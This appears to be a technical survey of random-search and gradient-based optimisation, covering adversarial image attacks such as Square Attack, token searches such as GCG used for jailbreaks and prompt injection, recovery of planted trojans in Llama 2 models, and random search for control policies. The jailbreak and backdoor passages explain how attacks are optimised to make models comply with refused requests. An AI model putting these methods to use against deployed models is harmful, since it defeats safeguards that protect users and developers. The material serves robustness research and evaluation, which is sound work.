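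| Shape, 100 pixels in total | Complete 3 × 3 windows | Complete 7 × 7 windows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 square | 64 | 16 |
| 5 × 20 rectangle | 54 | 0 |
| 2 × 50 strip | 0 | 0 |

A hundred pixels scattered at random over the image would almost never fill a window of either size.

The proof covers the shape of the change but not the choice of one sign per colour channel. Shared signs might help because the effects of neighbouring pixels can add up. If a 3 × 3 filter has nine equal weights, moving all nine pixels the same way changes its output nine times as much as moving one. If each pixel moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel and the average change is only about 2.5 times that of a single pixel. But a filter that detects edges has positive and negative weights that cancel over a uniform area, so it responds to a single-coloured square only along the border. Andriushchenko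 and colleagues justify the shared signs by observation, reporting that networks are particularly sensitive to such changes.

The argument concerns only the first layer and an upper limit on its response. It is a reason to try squares, but experiments are needed to show whether they lower the margin faster.

### What the squares contribute

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The limit *ε* was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 255 brightness steps, and each image was allowed at most 10,000 queries. Every version in the table below started from the same kind of striped pattern and changed the same number of pixels per step.

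| Pixels changed in one step | Signs within a colour channel | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Shared | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Shared | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Shared | 73 | 11 |

With shared signs, replacing scattered pixels with squares reduced the average number of queries from 339 to 73. With independent signs, the average fell from 401 to 153. Sharing signs saved only 15% of the queries when the pixels were scattered but more than half when they formed a square. This fits the argument about filters, since matching signs reinforce each other only if the pixels fall in the same window. Most of the benefit comes from changing neighbouring pixels together rather than from the exact shape, as rectangles needed only 20 more queries than squares.

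All five versions fooled ResNet-50 on every image, so on this undefended model the proposal distribution affected the attack's speed but not its success rate. Even the slowest version was far faster than expected from the theory for arbitrary directions. All five move between corners, which uses nearly the full allowance at every step, and stop as soon as the label changes, but the experiment does not measure how many queries these two features save.

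The best version of the search, which uses squares with shared signs, lacks the convergence guarantee of the slower version with independent signs. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a smooth objective without limits on the pixels, the slower version eventually reaches a point where the slope is close to zero. The proof requires the random changes to have some effect along every possible direction, and squares with shared signs do not meet this condition. For example, if the objective depends only on a fine pattern of alternating stripes, the effects within a square of even width cancel exactly. Shared signs still halve the average number of queries, presumably because ResNet-50's scores depend more on broad patches of colour than on fine patterns.

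### How rival attacks spend their queries

Square Attack's rivals also assume that neighbouring pixels should change together, but they use their queries differently.

The Bandits attack estimates the gradient by probing random directions, so it spends queries measuring the slope before it moves. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes two assumptions that reduce the number of probes. The first is that the gradient changes little between steps, so the attack can carry over its previous estimate. The second is that nearby pixels have similar gradients.

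Parsimonious divides the image into a coarse grid and tests whether switching a whole cell between −*ε* and +*ε* helps. It then divides the cells into smaller ones and repeats the process. SignHunter follows a similar sequence, but it was derived as a way to estimate the sign of the gradient in each cell. DFO-CMA is an evolution strategy, so it uses its queries on groups of candidates. It works with tiles whose size and position are fixed at the start.

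Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the attacks on three convolutional networks, with the same *ε* and budget as before. They had results for Parsimonious on only one of the networks. The table gives the average number of queries and, in brackets, the share of images on which the attack failed.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
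| Parsimonious | 722 (1.5%) | – | – |
| DFO-CMA, continuous values | 630 (0.8%) | 270 (0.0%) | 219 (0.1%) |
| DFO-CMA, corners only | 424 (2.3%) | 417 (1.2%) | 211 (0.5%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

SignHunter, the closest rival overall, needed 1.8 to 3.1 times as many queries on average as Square Attack. The averages include only successful attacks, which slightly disadvantages Square Attack because it also succeeded on some difficult images where the others failed. On VGG-16, some of Square Attack's success is due to its starting pattern. Its median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

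The ranking depends on the proposal distribution. With scattered pixels and independent signs, the same loop took 401 queries on ResNet-50, which would have put it well behind SignHunter and the continuous version of DFO-CMA, and roughly level with DFO-CMA's other version. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute Square Attack's advantage over earlier square-based attacks to placing squares anywhere rather than on a grid. The comparison cannot confirm this because the attacks also differ in several other ways.

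SimBA is a more direct comparison because it is also a random search that keeps only changes that help. It picks a direction at random from a fixed set of perpendicular directions, such as single pixels or wave patterns, and tries a small step forwards, then backwards if the first step doesn't help. Each step adds little, and because the directions are perpendicular, no later step can undo an earlier mistake. Krone and colleagues ran both attacks on Inception v3 with an L∞ limit of 0.05. SimBA succeeded on 84.8% of images with an average of 1,567 queries, while Square Attack succeeded on 99.6% with an average of 221. Some of this sevenfold difference in queries arises because SimBA's proposals are small steps meant for the L2 norm, which don't fit the L∞ threat model as well.

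### Sparse-RS and other shapes

Sparse-RS, which Croce and colleagues published in 2022, uses the same loop for attackers who may change only a few pixels, but to any colour. If the limit is *k* pixels, the search stores a list of *k* positions and their colours. Each proposal replaces some of these positions with new ones in random extreme colours, and the search accepts the change if the objective improves. The share of positions replaced falls during the run, just as the squares shrink in Square Attack. A version called Patch-RS confines the changes to a single patch, and each proposal either moves the patch or repaints part of it.

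A further change of shape brought another improvement. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers small parts of the image with thin rectangles, or strokes, at random angles. In most of the paper's untargeted tests, each stroke is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. The attack first builds a set of strokes, drawing 25 random candidates at a time and adding the best. It then removes one stroke at a time, tries 25 random replacements and keeps those that improve the objective. The main competing attack, IMPACT, uses an evolutionary search to design irregular patches made of several pieces.

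The following attack success rates are for a budget of 10,000 queries and a nominal limit of 2% of the image. ViT-B/16 is a *vision transformer*, a network that cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and relates them to one another.

| Classifier and goal | Patch-RS | IMPACT | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, any wrong label | 93.6% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| VGG-16, any wrong label | 94.4% | 95.2% | 100% |
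| ViT-B/16, any wrong label | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 20.0% | 57.8% | 43.0% |
| VGG-16, targeted | 30.8% | 35.4% | 80.0% |
| ViT-B/16, targeted | 17.8% | 48.2% | 70.8% |

The stroke attack beat Patch-RS in every row and IMPACT in all but one. It also took much less computation. In a separate run on ResNet-50, it took 0.22 seconds per image, compared with 0.77 for Patch-RS and 22.53 for IMPACT.

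The comparison in the table is only approximate because the attacks have different constraints. The stroke attack applies its area limit to the average of a batch of images, so it may cover more than 2% of some of them. Patch-RS must also keep its changes in one place, whereas 2% of a 224-pixel image is enough for about 21 strokes in different places. Being able to spread the strokes out may explain why one-pixel-wide strokes work so well even though they contain no complete filter window. A stroke can replace a pixel's colour entirely, so covering several important parts of an object may matter more than filling windows. Square Attack's squares therefore suit small changes spread over the whole image, and other threat models may need other shapes.

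For attacks that may change any small set of pixels, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) names BruSLe as the leading method. BruSLe adapts its proposals during the attack, using a Bayesian model to learn which pixels to change.

### Gradient masking

A defence can make a classifier's gradients useless to an attacker without making the classifier much harder to fool. This is called *gradient masking*. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attack no direction to follow. The classifier appears robust when tested with such an attack, but a larger change, still within the allowed size, can push many pixels to a different level and change the label.

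Gradient masking affects both white-box attacks and black-box attacks that estimate a slope from small differences. Square Attack avoids it by comparing images that are far apart, since it can change each number by up to 2*ε*.

Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its developers had used *adversarial training*, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples by training it on them. The changes in those examples were limited by the L∞ norm, whereas the test allowed changes with an L2 norm of up to 2.5. Square Attack uses different proposals for the L2 norm. Each one removes the perturbation from one random window and strengthens it in another, keeping the overall L2 norm at the limit.

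The white-box attack was *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed region whenever it leaves. The black-box attacks could query the network up to 10,000 times per image. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 1 restart | 69.2% |
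| PGD, 10 restarts | 51.3% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| Square Attack, single run | 2.4% |

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. A tester who relied on 100 restarts of PGD would have concluded that the network withstands attacks on more than a third of the images, when the true figure is at most 2.4%.

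Square Attack's success depended on suitable proposals as well as on not needing a gradient. SimBA also uses only comparisons, but it left 75.8% of the images correctly classified. SignHunter did worse still because it searched only the corners of a cube inside the allowed ball, which are a poor choice for the L2 norm.

Two other defences, Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing, gave similar results on MNIST. A single run of PGD left robust accuracy at 62.4% for Clean Logit Pairing and 70.6% for Logit Squeezing, and it took 10,000 restarts to reduce these figures to 4.1% and 5.0%. One run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries left robust accuracy at 6.1% and 2.6%.

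Square Attack has less of an advantage where gradients are informative. When tested with the L∞ changes that the adversarially trained MNIST network was trained to resist, Square Attack needed 50 restarts to reduce the network's robust accuracy to 88.25%, while the best white-box attack reduced it to 88.13%. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for evaluating defences, combines Square Attack with white-box methods, so testers who use it get the benefit of both.

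### Newer attacks and newer classifiers

Square Attack is still the usual baseline for attacks that use only the target's scores, although it no longer performs best in every comparison. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 query-based attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on ImageNet. Among the score-based attacks, Square Attack was the best that used random search, but MCG, which also uses surrogate models, was the best overall.

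Researchers who design defences still test them against Square Attack. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses only Square Attack and modified versions of it, on the grounds that BlackboxBench had identified it as the strongest attack of its kind. That is accurate only among attacks that don't use surrogate models.

RIBA, which Krone and colleagues proposed in September 2026, learns its proposal distribution during the attack. After each query, it trains a small network to predict how well a perturbation will work, then shifts its proposals towards perturbations with high predicted scores. The table gives the average number of queries, with medians in brackets.

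| Classifier | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 233 (116) | 147 (67) | 107 (50) |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 1,567 (1,021) | 221 (31) | 239 (66) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,154 (690) | 204 (102) | 311 (79) |

RIBA's clearest win was on ResNet-18, the classifier its designers had used to tune its settings. On Inception v3, Square Attack was faster on most images, but RIBA averaged fewer queries on the hardest 5% (2,069 against 2,779). On ViT-B/16, RIBA was faster on the typical image but averaged more queries overall, so it must have been much slower on some images.

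RIBA learns some things from its queries, but on ImageNet it also has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels should change together. It chooses a perturbation at a low resolution, mostly 32 × 32, and then enlarges it to the size of the image. Square Attack builds in the same assumption by drawing squares.

Square Attack fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 on 99.9% of images and needed slightly fewer queries on average than on Inception v3. Its median number of queries, however, was more than three times as high, so fewer attacks succeeded quickly. Andriushchenko and colleagues had designed the attack's striped starting pattern for convolutional networks, and Krone and colleagues blame this pattern for the higher median on ViT-B/16. Their experiment does not separate the effect of the stripes from that of the squares.

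Adversarially trained classifiers are much harder to fool. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 14 black-box attacks on such models, using ImageNet photographs and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Square Attack, with 1,000 queries per image, was the strongest of the 14 but much weaker than AutoAttack.

| Adversarially trained classifier | Next-best black-box attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
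|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.29% | 16.05% | 43.84% |
| Swin-L, a large transformer | 1.65% | 8.65% | 25.98% |

Some of the other attacks used surrogate models with ordinary training, which put them at a disadvantage here. One of them reached 12.55% on Swin-L, more than Square Attack, once its surrogates included adversarially trained models. The results qualify the finding by Liu, Chen and colleagues that zeroth-order attacks can be as effective as the best white-box attacks. Square Attack found only about a third as many adversarial examples as AutoAttack on these models with this number of queries. A larger query budget might narrow the difference.

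Square Attack is also a poor choice for finding the smallest change that fools a classifier, because its proposals use nearly all of the allowed perturbation from the start. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares it with a general-purpose zeroth-order method on 100 selected images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Square Attack succeeded on every image. The general-purpose method also did so on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but succeeded less often on ImageNet. It found substantially smaller perturbations on all three datasets.

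Chat models that accept images are harder to attack because many return only text. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, used Square Attack's proposals with only the models' written answers as feedback. The success rate ranged from 5% to 51% across ten models released in 2024 and 2025. On nine of the ten, adversarial images prepared in advance on surrogate models worked better.

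## Searching over text tokens, with and without gradients

Pixels can change by small amounts, but a search over text has to replace whole tokens. There are |*V*|^*L* possible sequences of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens. Meta's Llama 2 language models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which can form about 3.4 × 10^22 sequences of five tokens and about 4 × 10^67 sequences of fifteen. Each 15-token sequence has about 480,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token, whereas the hidden ten-bit string had ten neighbours that differed from it in one bit.

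Tokens also have no useful order. Each has a number, but tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common, so a search cannot take a smaller step by choosing a nearby number. It can only change fewer tokens at once, down to one.

The feedback is often better than this might suggest. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so someone who wants a particular output can measure how likely it is. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, use a typical objective. If *x* is the input and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the target text, they minimise

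*F*(*x*) = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …].

This number, the *loss*, falls as the target becomes more likely and reaches zero when the target is certain, so a search can keep a swap that helps only slightly, as in the version of the puzzle that counts correct bits. Most comparisons of token searches come from research on *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. In that research, the target text is usually the opening of a compliant answer.

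### Predicting the effect of a swap

A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the list has 4,096 numbers. The loss changes smoothly with these numbers, so it has a gradient, even though only about 32,000 of the possible lists correspond to real tokens.

Let *e* be the embedding of the current token, *e*′ the embedding of a possible replacement and *g* the gradient of the loss at *e*. The predicted change in the loss is

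(*e*′ − *e*) · *g*.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes several attacks that choose tokens using a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as linear. With one gradient calculation, an attack can estimate the effect of all 480,000 possible single-token swaps in a 15-token sequence, whereas measuring them would take 480,000 queries.

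The prediction is reliable only close to *e*, and the replacement may be far away. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the formula also mixes direction with distance. Suppose one token is one unit away, directly downhill, and another is three units away, at 60 degrees to the downhill direction. The formula predicts a 50% larger improvement from the second token, although the slope is more likely to have changed over the longer distance. TAO-Attack therefore prioritises direction when it ranks tokens.

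### One loop, two candidate lists

*Greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these predictions only to draw up a shortlist:

```
x ← a starting sequence of L tokens
repeat until the budget runs out:
    for each position: list the k tokens with the best predicted effect
    draw B one-token swaps at random from these lists
    measure the objective after each swap
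    x ← x with the best of the B swaps
```

Replacing each list with the whole vocabulary gives a gradient-free version of the same loop. Random search also usually keeps a swap only if it lowers the loss, while GCG as described here makes the best of the *B* swaps even if all of them increase the loss.

GCG measures the true loss before choosing a swap, so a poor prediction wastes a query but does not by itself lead to a bad choice. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the gradient with an estimate from a trained predictor, which does not have to be exact.

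Rando and Vaiter's *greedy random search* is a very simple gradient-free version. It visits the positions in a fixed order, draws *B* tokens uniformly from the vocabulary at each one, and keeps the best if it lowers the loss. Their experiments used a 100-token sequence, a *B* of 5 and a budget of 100,000 evaluations, so each position got 1,000 draws, enough to try about 3% of a 32,000-token vocabulary. They used the method to find out how hard a task was and did not compare it with other optimisers. The search in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) differs mainly in replacing a few neighbouring tokens at a random position.

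Leaving out the gradient saves little computation. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new gradient-guided attacks, uses the standard estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. A gradient requires one of each, so it takes about as much computation as three evaluations, or less than a tenth of a GCG step with 32 candidates. The main advantages of the gradient-free version are that it needs less memory and works on models that return only probabilities.

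### How well the gradient ranks the swaps

If the predictions were accurate, the gradient would rank most of the helpful swaps near the top. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested this in *ADAPT*, using Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Their task was *feature visualisation*, finding the text that most strongly activates a chosen direction in a model's internal activity. The directions came from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to break this activity into many separate features.

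For 50 of these directions, Cardoso and colleagues took sequences from earlier GCG searches and generated new swaps in two ways. Half came from GCG's usual procedure, with a shortlist of the 1,024 tokens ranked best by the gradient. The other half came from the model's own predictions of likely tokens, without using the gradient. They then recorded the gradient's ranking of each swap that improved the objective.

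Within the shortlist, the swaps that helped were spread almost uniformly over the ranks, but those at the top ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain because their improvements were larger. GCG uses only the best swap from each batch, so a ranking that occasionally leads to a very good swap can be useful even if it barely predicts which swaps help at all.

The gradient-free swaps covered a wider range of ranks, and the best-ranked bins held a disproportionate share of the improvements. The share was nearly flat across the middle ranks and rose again among the worst-ranked tokens, most of which were punctuation and formatting that the gradient had ranked too low. When Cardoso and colleagues instead drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, improvements were again more common at the better ranks.

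These results are compatible because a shortlist of 1,024 is the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens. The gradient seems able to separate promising tokens from unpromising ones across the vocabulary, but not to order the tokens inside the shortlist. GCG draws from the shortlist at random, which suits such a coarse signal better than always taking the top-ranked token would.

The measurements may not hold for other objectives. Some of the features respond to a single token, so the objective can be almost flat until the search happens to find that token, whereas many different tokens can affect the probability of a target sentence. The study also covered only one model family and mostly ten-token sequences.

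Even within this one model, the value of the gradient varied by layer. GCG did better than BEAST, a gradient-free method that builds text from tokens the model considers likely, on features from the early layers, but BEAST was slightly ahead on the last layers. GCG reached a higher activation than BEAST on 56.4% of the 486 features in the main test, though the two methods ran with their usual settings rather than equal numbers of queries. ADAPT, which uses both kinds of swap and starts from a beam search, beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and BEAST on 84.0%.

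### Replacing the gradient with random numbers

A more direct test is to remove the gradient from an optimiser and leave the rest unchanged. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) did this in *TROPT*, which compares 14 optimisers on a jailbreak objective, given equal computation. They used four open models, 15 requests and three random seeds, and ranked the optimisers by the lowest loss each reached.

| Optimiser | Source of the shortlist | Approximate mean rank out of 14 |
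|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient, with small changes to GCG's sampling | 3 |
| MAC | Gradient, averaged over steps | 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers in place of PAL's gradient | 5 |

A difference in mean rank had to be at least 1.48 to be statistically significant, so RAL, the best optimiser that used no gradients, did not differ significantly from GCG. The gradient's effect is clearer from comparing RAL with PAL, because RAL is PAL without the gradient. RAL ranked about two places lower, so the gradient did help, by roughly as much as the small changes in sampling that separate PAL from GCG. Ranks do not measure how large the differences in loss were.

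The optimisers ranked in a similar order when Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four embedding models, which search engines use to match texts by meaning. Some gradient-based methods performed poorly. HotFlip, the earliest of them in the comparison, came last by a significant margin, and two methods that search the continuous embedding space also ranked well below RAL.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a similar test on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On a Qwen model, GCG with randomly chosen replacements did about as well as ordinary GCG and sometimes better. The paper concludes that gradients have limited benefit in token-level attacks on language models.

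*Claudini* gives strong evidence against such a general conclusion. In its comparison, each optimiser searches for 15 tokens that make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. The input contains no other text, and every method gets the same amount of computation. The table shows the mean loss on targets that the designers of the new attacks had not used. PRS is the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues without its prompt template or special starting text, and RAILS is another gradient-free local search.

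| Model | GCG | PRS | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 12.03 | 12.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 9.82 | 11.11 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 17.45 | 17.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 12.74 | 13.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 9.62 | 10.52 |
| Average | 4.43 | 12.33 | 13.01 |

GCG won by a wide margin on every model. Even the best of the four gradient-free methods in *Claudini* had an average loss of 10.51. TAO-Attack's ranking, without the parts designed for jailbreaks, averaged 3.26 and beat GCG on all five models, which supports its criticism of the usual formula. But some gradient-based methods did worse than random search, with average losses above 15.

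The two sets of results may differ because helpful swaps are rarer in one setting than in the other. Suppose an optimiser tries 32 swaps per step and a gradient shortlist makes helpful swaps ten times as common. If 10% of all swaps help, random draws find at least one in 97% of steps, so the shortlist can add almost nothing. If only 0.1% help, random draws find one in 3% of steps, and the shortlist raises this to 27%. A plausible answer to a request fits the rest of the input fairly well, so many swaps may make it likelier. Ten random tokens don't fit the input, and probably only a few particular swaps make them likelier.

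This explanation is untested. *Claudini* did not include RAL, which may simply be a better gradient-free search than PRS or RAILS. Running RAL on random targets would help separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the task.

### Cutting the vocabulary

A search can also shorten its candidate list with knowledge from outside the search. Suppose someone hides a sequence of five tokens and scores each guess by the number of correct tokens. A search that starts with all five wrong, replaces one random token at a time and keeps improvements needs on average

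5 × |*V*| × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)

queries. That is about 365,000 for a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, but only about 570 if the searcher can narrow the choice to 50 tokens that include the right ones. Few changes to the optimiser could save as much.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a 2024 competition that posed a real problem of this kind. The organisers trained five copies of a Llama 2 model to answer safely except when a secret string, or *trojan*, followed the question. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible, as measured by a separate *reward model* for safety. Gradients could not pass from the reward model's score back to the string.

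The winning team used random search, changing one token at a time. It reasoned that a trojan's tokens must have appeared unusually often in training, so their embeddings should have moved further than those of other tokens. All five models had started from the same weights, so the team could look for this movement by comparing them. For each pair of models, it listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most. It then kept only those that appeared in all four lists involving the model under attack.

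This cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the fifth. Andriushchenko and colleagues searched only for five-token strings, so the number of possible strings for those four models fell from about 3.4 × 10^22 to between 39 million and 916 million. They report the following average safety scores, where lower means more harmful and so more successful.

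| Method | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 2.78 | 2.55 | 2.05 | 3.34 | 1.94 | 12.66 |
| Third place | −5.98 | −5.20 | −4.63 | −4.51 | 0.42 | −19.89 |
| Second place | −5.73 | −6.46 | −4.84 | −4.93 | −7.26 | −29.21 |
| Random search on the shortlist | −6.30 | −6.98 | −5.52 | −4.70 | −6.73 | −30.22 |
| True trojans | −11.96 | −7.20 | −5.76 | −4.93 | −7.63 | −37.48 |

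Random search came within one point of the true trojan on four models. Most of its total shortfall was on Model 1, which had the shortlist of 480 tokens. One model is not enough to show that the shortlist was the cause, especially as Model 1's true trojan was also unusually effective.

The team in second place shortlisted tokens in much the same way but searched them quite differently. It compared how strongly each ordering of the tokens affected the models' internal representations, which avoided running the reward model on every candidate. The two teams' totals differ by only one point, which suggests that the shortlist mattered more than the search. The third-placed team combined a genetic algorithm with GCG and did not use the embedding shortlist. It finished more than nine points behind second place, but nearly eight of those points came from Model 5. Measuring exactly how much the shortlist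 contributed would require running the same random search on the full vocabulary.

The actual winning entry combined gradients with random search for Models 1 and 4. The team used gradients to select 1,024 tokens that made the models' standard refusal less likely, then ran random search on those tokens. The entry's official total was −33.41, against −29.70 for second place and −37.73 for the true trojans. These totals come from a slightly different evaluation from the figures in the table.

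Most of the improvement over the embedding shortlist came from Model 4, where the score fell from −4.70 to −7.09. The string found there scored better than the true trojan and shared no tokens with it. The embedding shortlist was designed to recover the trojan and had apparently excluded tokens that could do better. Restricting the search therefore helps only if good solutions remain, and a list of 1,024 tokens can be better than a list of 50.

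Building either shortlist required the models' weights, so an attacker who could only query the models could not have done it. Rando and colleagues add that a tester will rarely have several models with the same origin and different trojans to compare.

Without such a clue, recovering a planted string can be much harder. In a different competition in 2023, teams knew the outputs that 1,000 trojans in a single model were meant to produce and had to work out the trojans. The best entries scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for similarity to the planted strings. Maloyan and colleagues note that this was no better than sampling random sentences that resembled the known examples. Gradient-based searches could find text that produced the right outputs, but a great many unplanted strings also produced them, so the objective did not distinguish the planted strings from the others. A better optimiser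 would not have solved that problem.

### Searches with and without feedback

An attacker who can only query a model has to rely on its scores. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) compared three ways of using them against Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question about a text with a probability for each option. The question was whether an email mentioned a machine-learning course, and the attacker could add a short text at the end of the email to change a correct "yes" to "no".

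All three methods started from the same text, made the same kinds of edits and drew replacement words from the same short fixed list. They differed in how they chose the text to edit:

- Mutation without feedback always edited the starting text and ignored the scores.
- Hill climbing kept the best text so far and edited that, which makes it a form of accept-if-better random search.
- Evolutionary search kept the 16 best texts, edited them and sometimes combined two of them.

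Each method had 1,500 queries per email. The table shows the highest probability of the wrong answer that each method reached, or the query at which it changed the answer.

| Method | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation without feedback | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Hill climbing | Changed at query 964 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Evolutionary search | Changed at query 1,089 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

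Three emails are far too few to rank hill climbing against evolutionary search. Each method changed one answer, and hill climbing did so slightly sooner. Evolutionary search came much closer on the other two emails, where a small increase in the probability would have changed the result. Chance could easily explain differences of this size. In the paper's main experiment, which allowed 2,000 queries, evolutionary search from the same starting text succeeded in only four of eight runs.

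The advantage of using feedback is clearer, because both methods that used it did far better on all three emails. But the comparison probably overstates the value of the scores, because mutation without feedback never moved more than a few edits from the starting text, while the other two methods could build up changes over many steps. Liu and colleagues did not test blind sampling from a wider range of texts, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the scores and how much from being able to move further from the starting text.

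## Random baselines for policies, training settings and programs

Attacks are a fairly easy test for a simple optimiser because they end at the first success. Training a controller, tuning a neural network or searching for a better program is usually an attempt to get the best result the budget allows. Simple random methods have done well on these tasks too: random-direction gradient estimation for controllers, blind random sampling for training settings, and both blind sampling and accept-if-better search for programs.

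### Control policies

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state, and the goal of training is to find the policy that earns the most reward. The usual test tasks for continuous control reward simulated bodies for moving forward in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In 2018 the standard approach was to explore in the space of actions. *Policy gradient* methods add randomness to each action and make the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

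Mania and colleagues changed the policy's weights at random. The policy was a single matrix *M* that turned the body's sensor readings directly into actions.

```
M ← a matrix of zeros
repeat until the budget runs out:
    draw N random matrices δ of the same shape as M
    for each δ: run one episode with M + νδ and one with M − νδ
    keep the b directions whose better episode earned the most
    σ ← standard deviation of the rewards in those 2b episodes
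    M ← M + α/(bσ) × the sum of (r₊ − r₋)·δ over those directions
```

An episode is one complete run of the simulation, and *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the rewards of the two episodes in a pair. If *M* + *νδ* gets a reward of 900 and *M* − *νδ* gets 700, the update moves *M* in the direction of *δ* by an amount proportional to the difference, 200.

Dividing by *σ* keeps the step length steady. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, rewards vary more as training progresses, because a small change to a good policy can make the body fall over early. Without the division, steps after 300 updates would have been a thousand times longer than at the start.

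The most important addition was state normalisation. If one sensor reading ranges from 90 to 100 and another from −1 to 1, the same change to a weight affects the action about a hundred times more when it applies to the larger reading. The algorithm therefore subtracts each reading's running average and divides by its standard deviation. Mania and colleagues show that this is equivalent to drawing smaller random changes for the weights on widely varying readings, so normalisation improves the proposal distribution. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to reach a set reward.

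| Task | Raw readings, all directions | Normalised readings, all directions | Normalised readings, best directions | Natural policy gradient, better of two policy types | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 427 | 427 | 1,450 | Not reached |
| Hopper | 89,493 | 3,013 | 1,973 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,240 | 2,720 | 1,707 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 392,000 | 89,600 | 24,000 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
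| Ant | 101,066 | 60,533 | 20,800 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | Not reached | 142,600 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | Unknown |

Normalisation cut the number of episodes needed on Hopper thirtyfold and made Humanoid solvable, although it slowed learning on Swimmer. With all its additions, the method needed fewer episodes than the natural policy gradient on five tasks and slightly more on Humanoid. This comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favour, because Mania and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest average episode counts on the same three random seeds they report, and took the competing methods' results from earlier papers.

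Mania and colleagues also removed Humanoid's survival bonus from the training objective, restoring it only to measure the final policies. The bonus is 5 points for every time step in which Humanoid has not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points. With the bonus included, the search kept finding policies that stood still.

The method took a median of 16 hours of processor time to reach a reward of 6,000 on Humanoid, compared with 240 hours for Evolution Strategies, the fastest competing method. Evolution Strategies also estimates gradients from random directions, but it trains neural networks and has more parts. The fifteenfold reduction therefore shows the advantage of a linear policy and a simpler algorithm, not of random directions over policy gradients.

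Because each run took little computation, Mania and colleagues could repeat the training with 100 random seeds. About 70% of the runs succeeded on every task except Walker2d, where only 20% did. Some runs were merely slow, while others settled on a poor way of moving. Some of the slower Humanoid runs produced policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or swirled.

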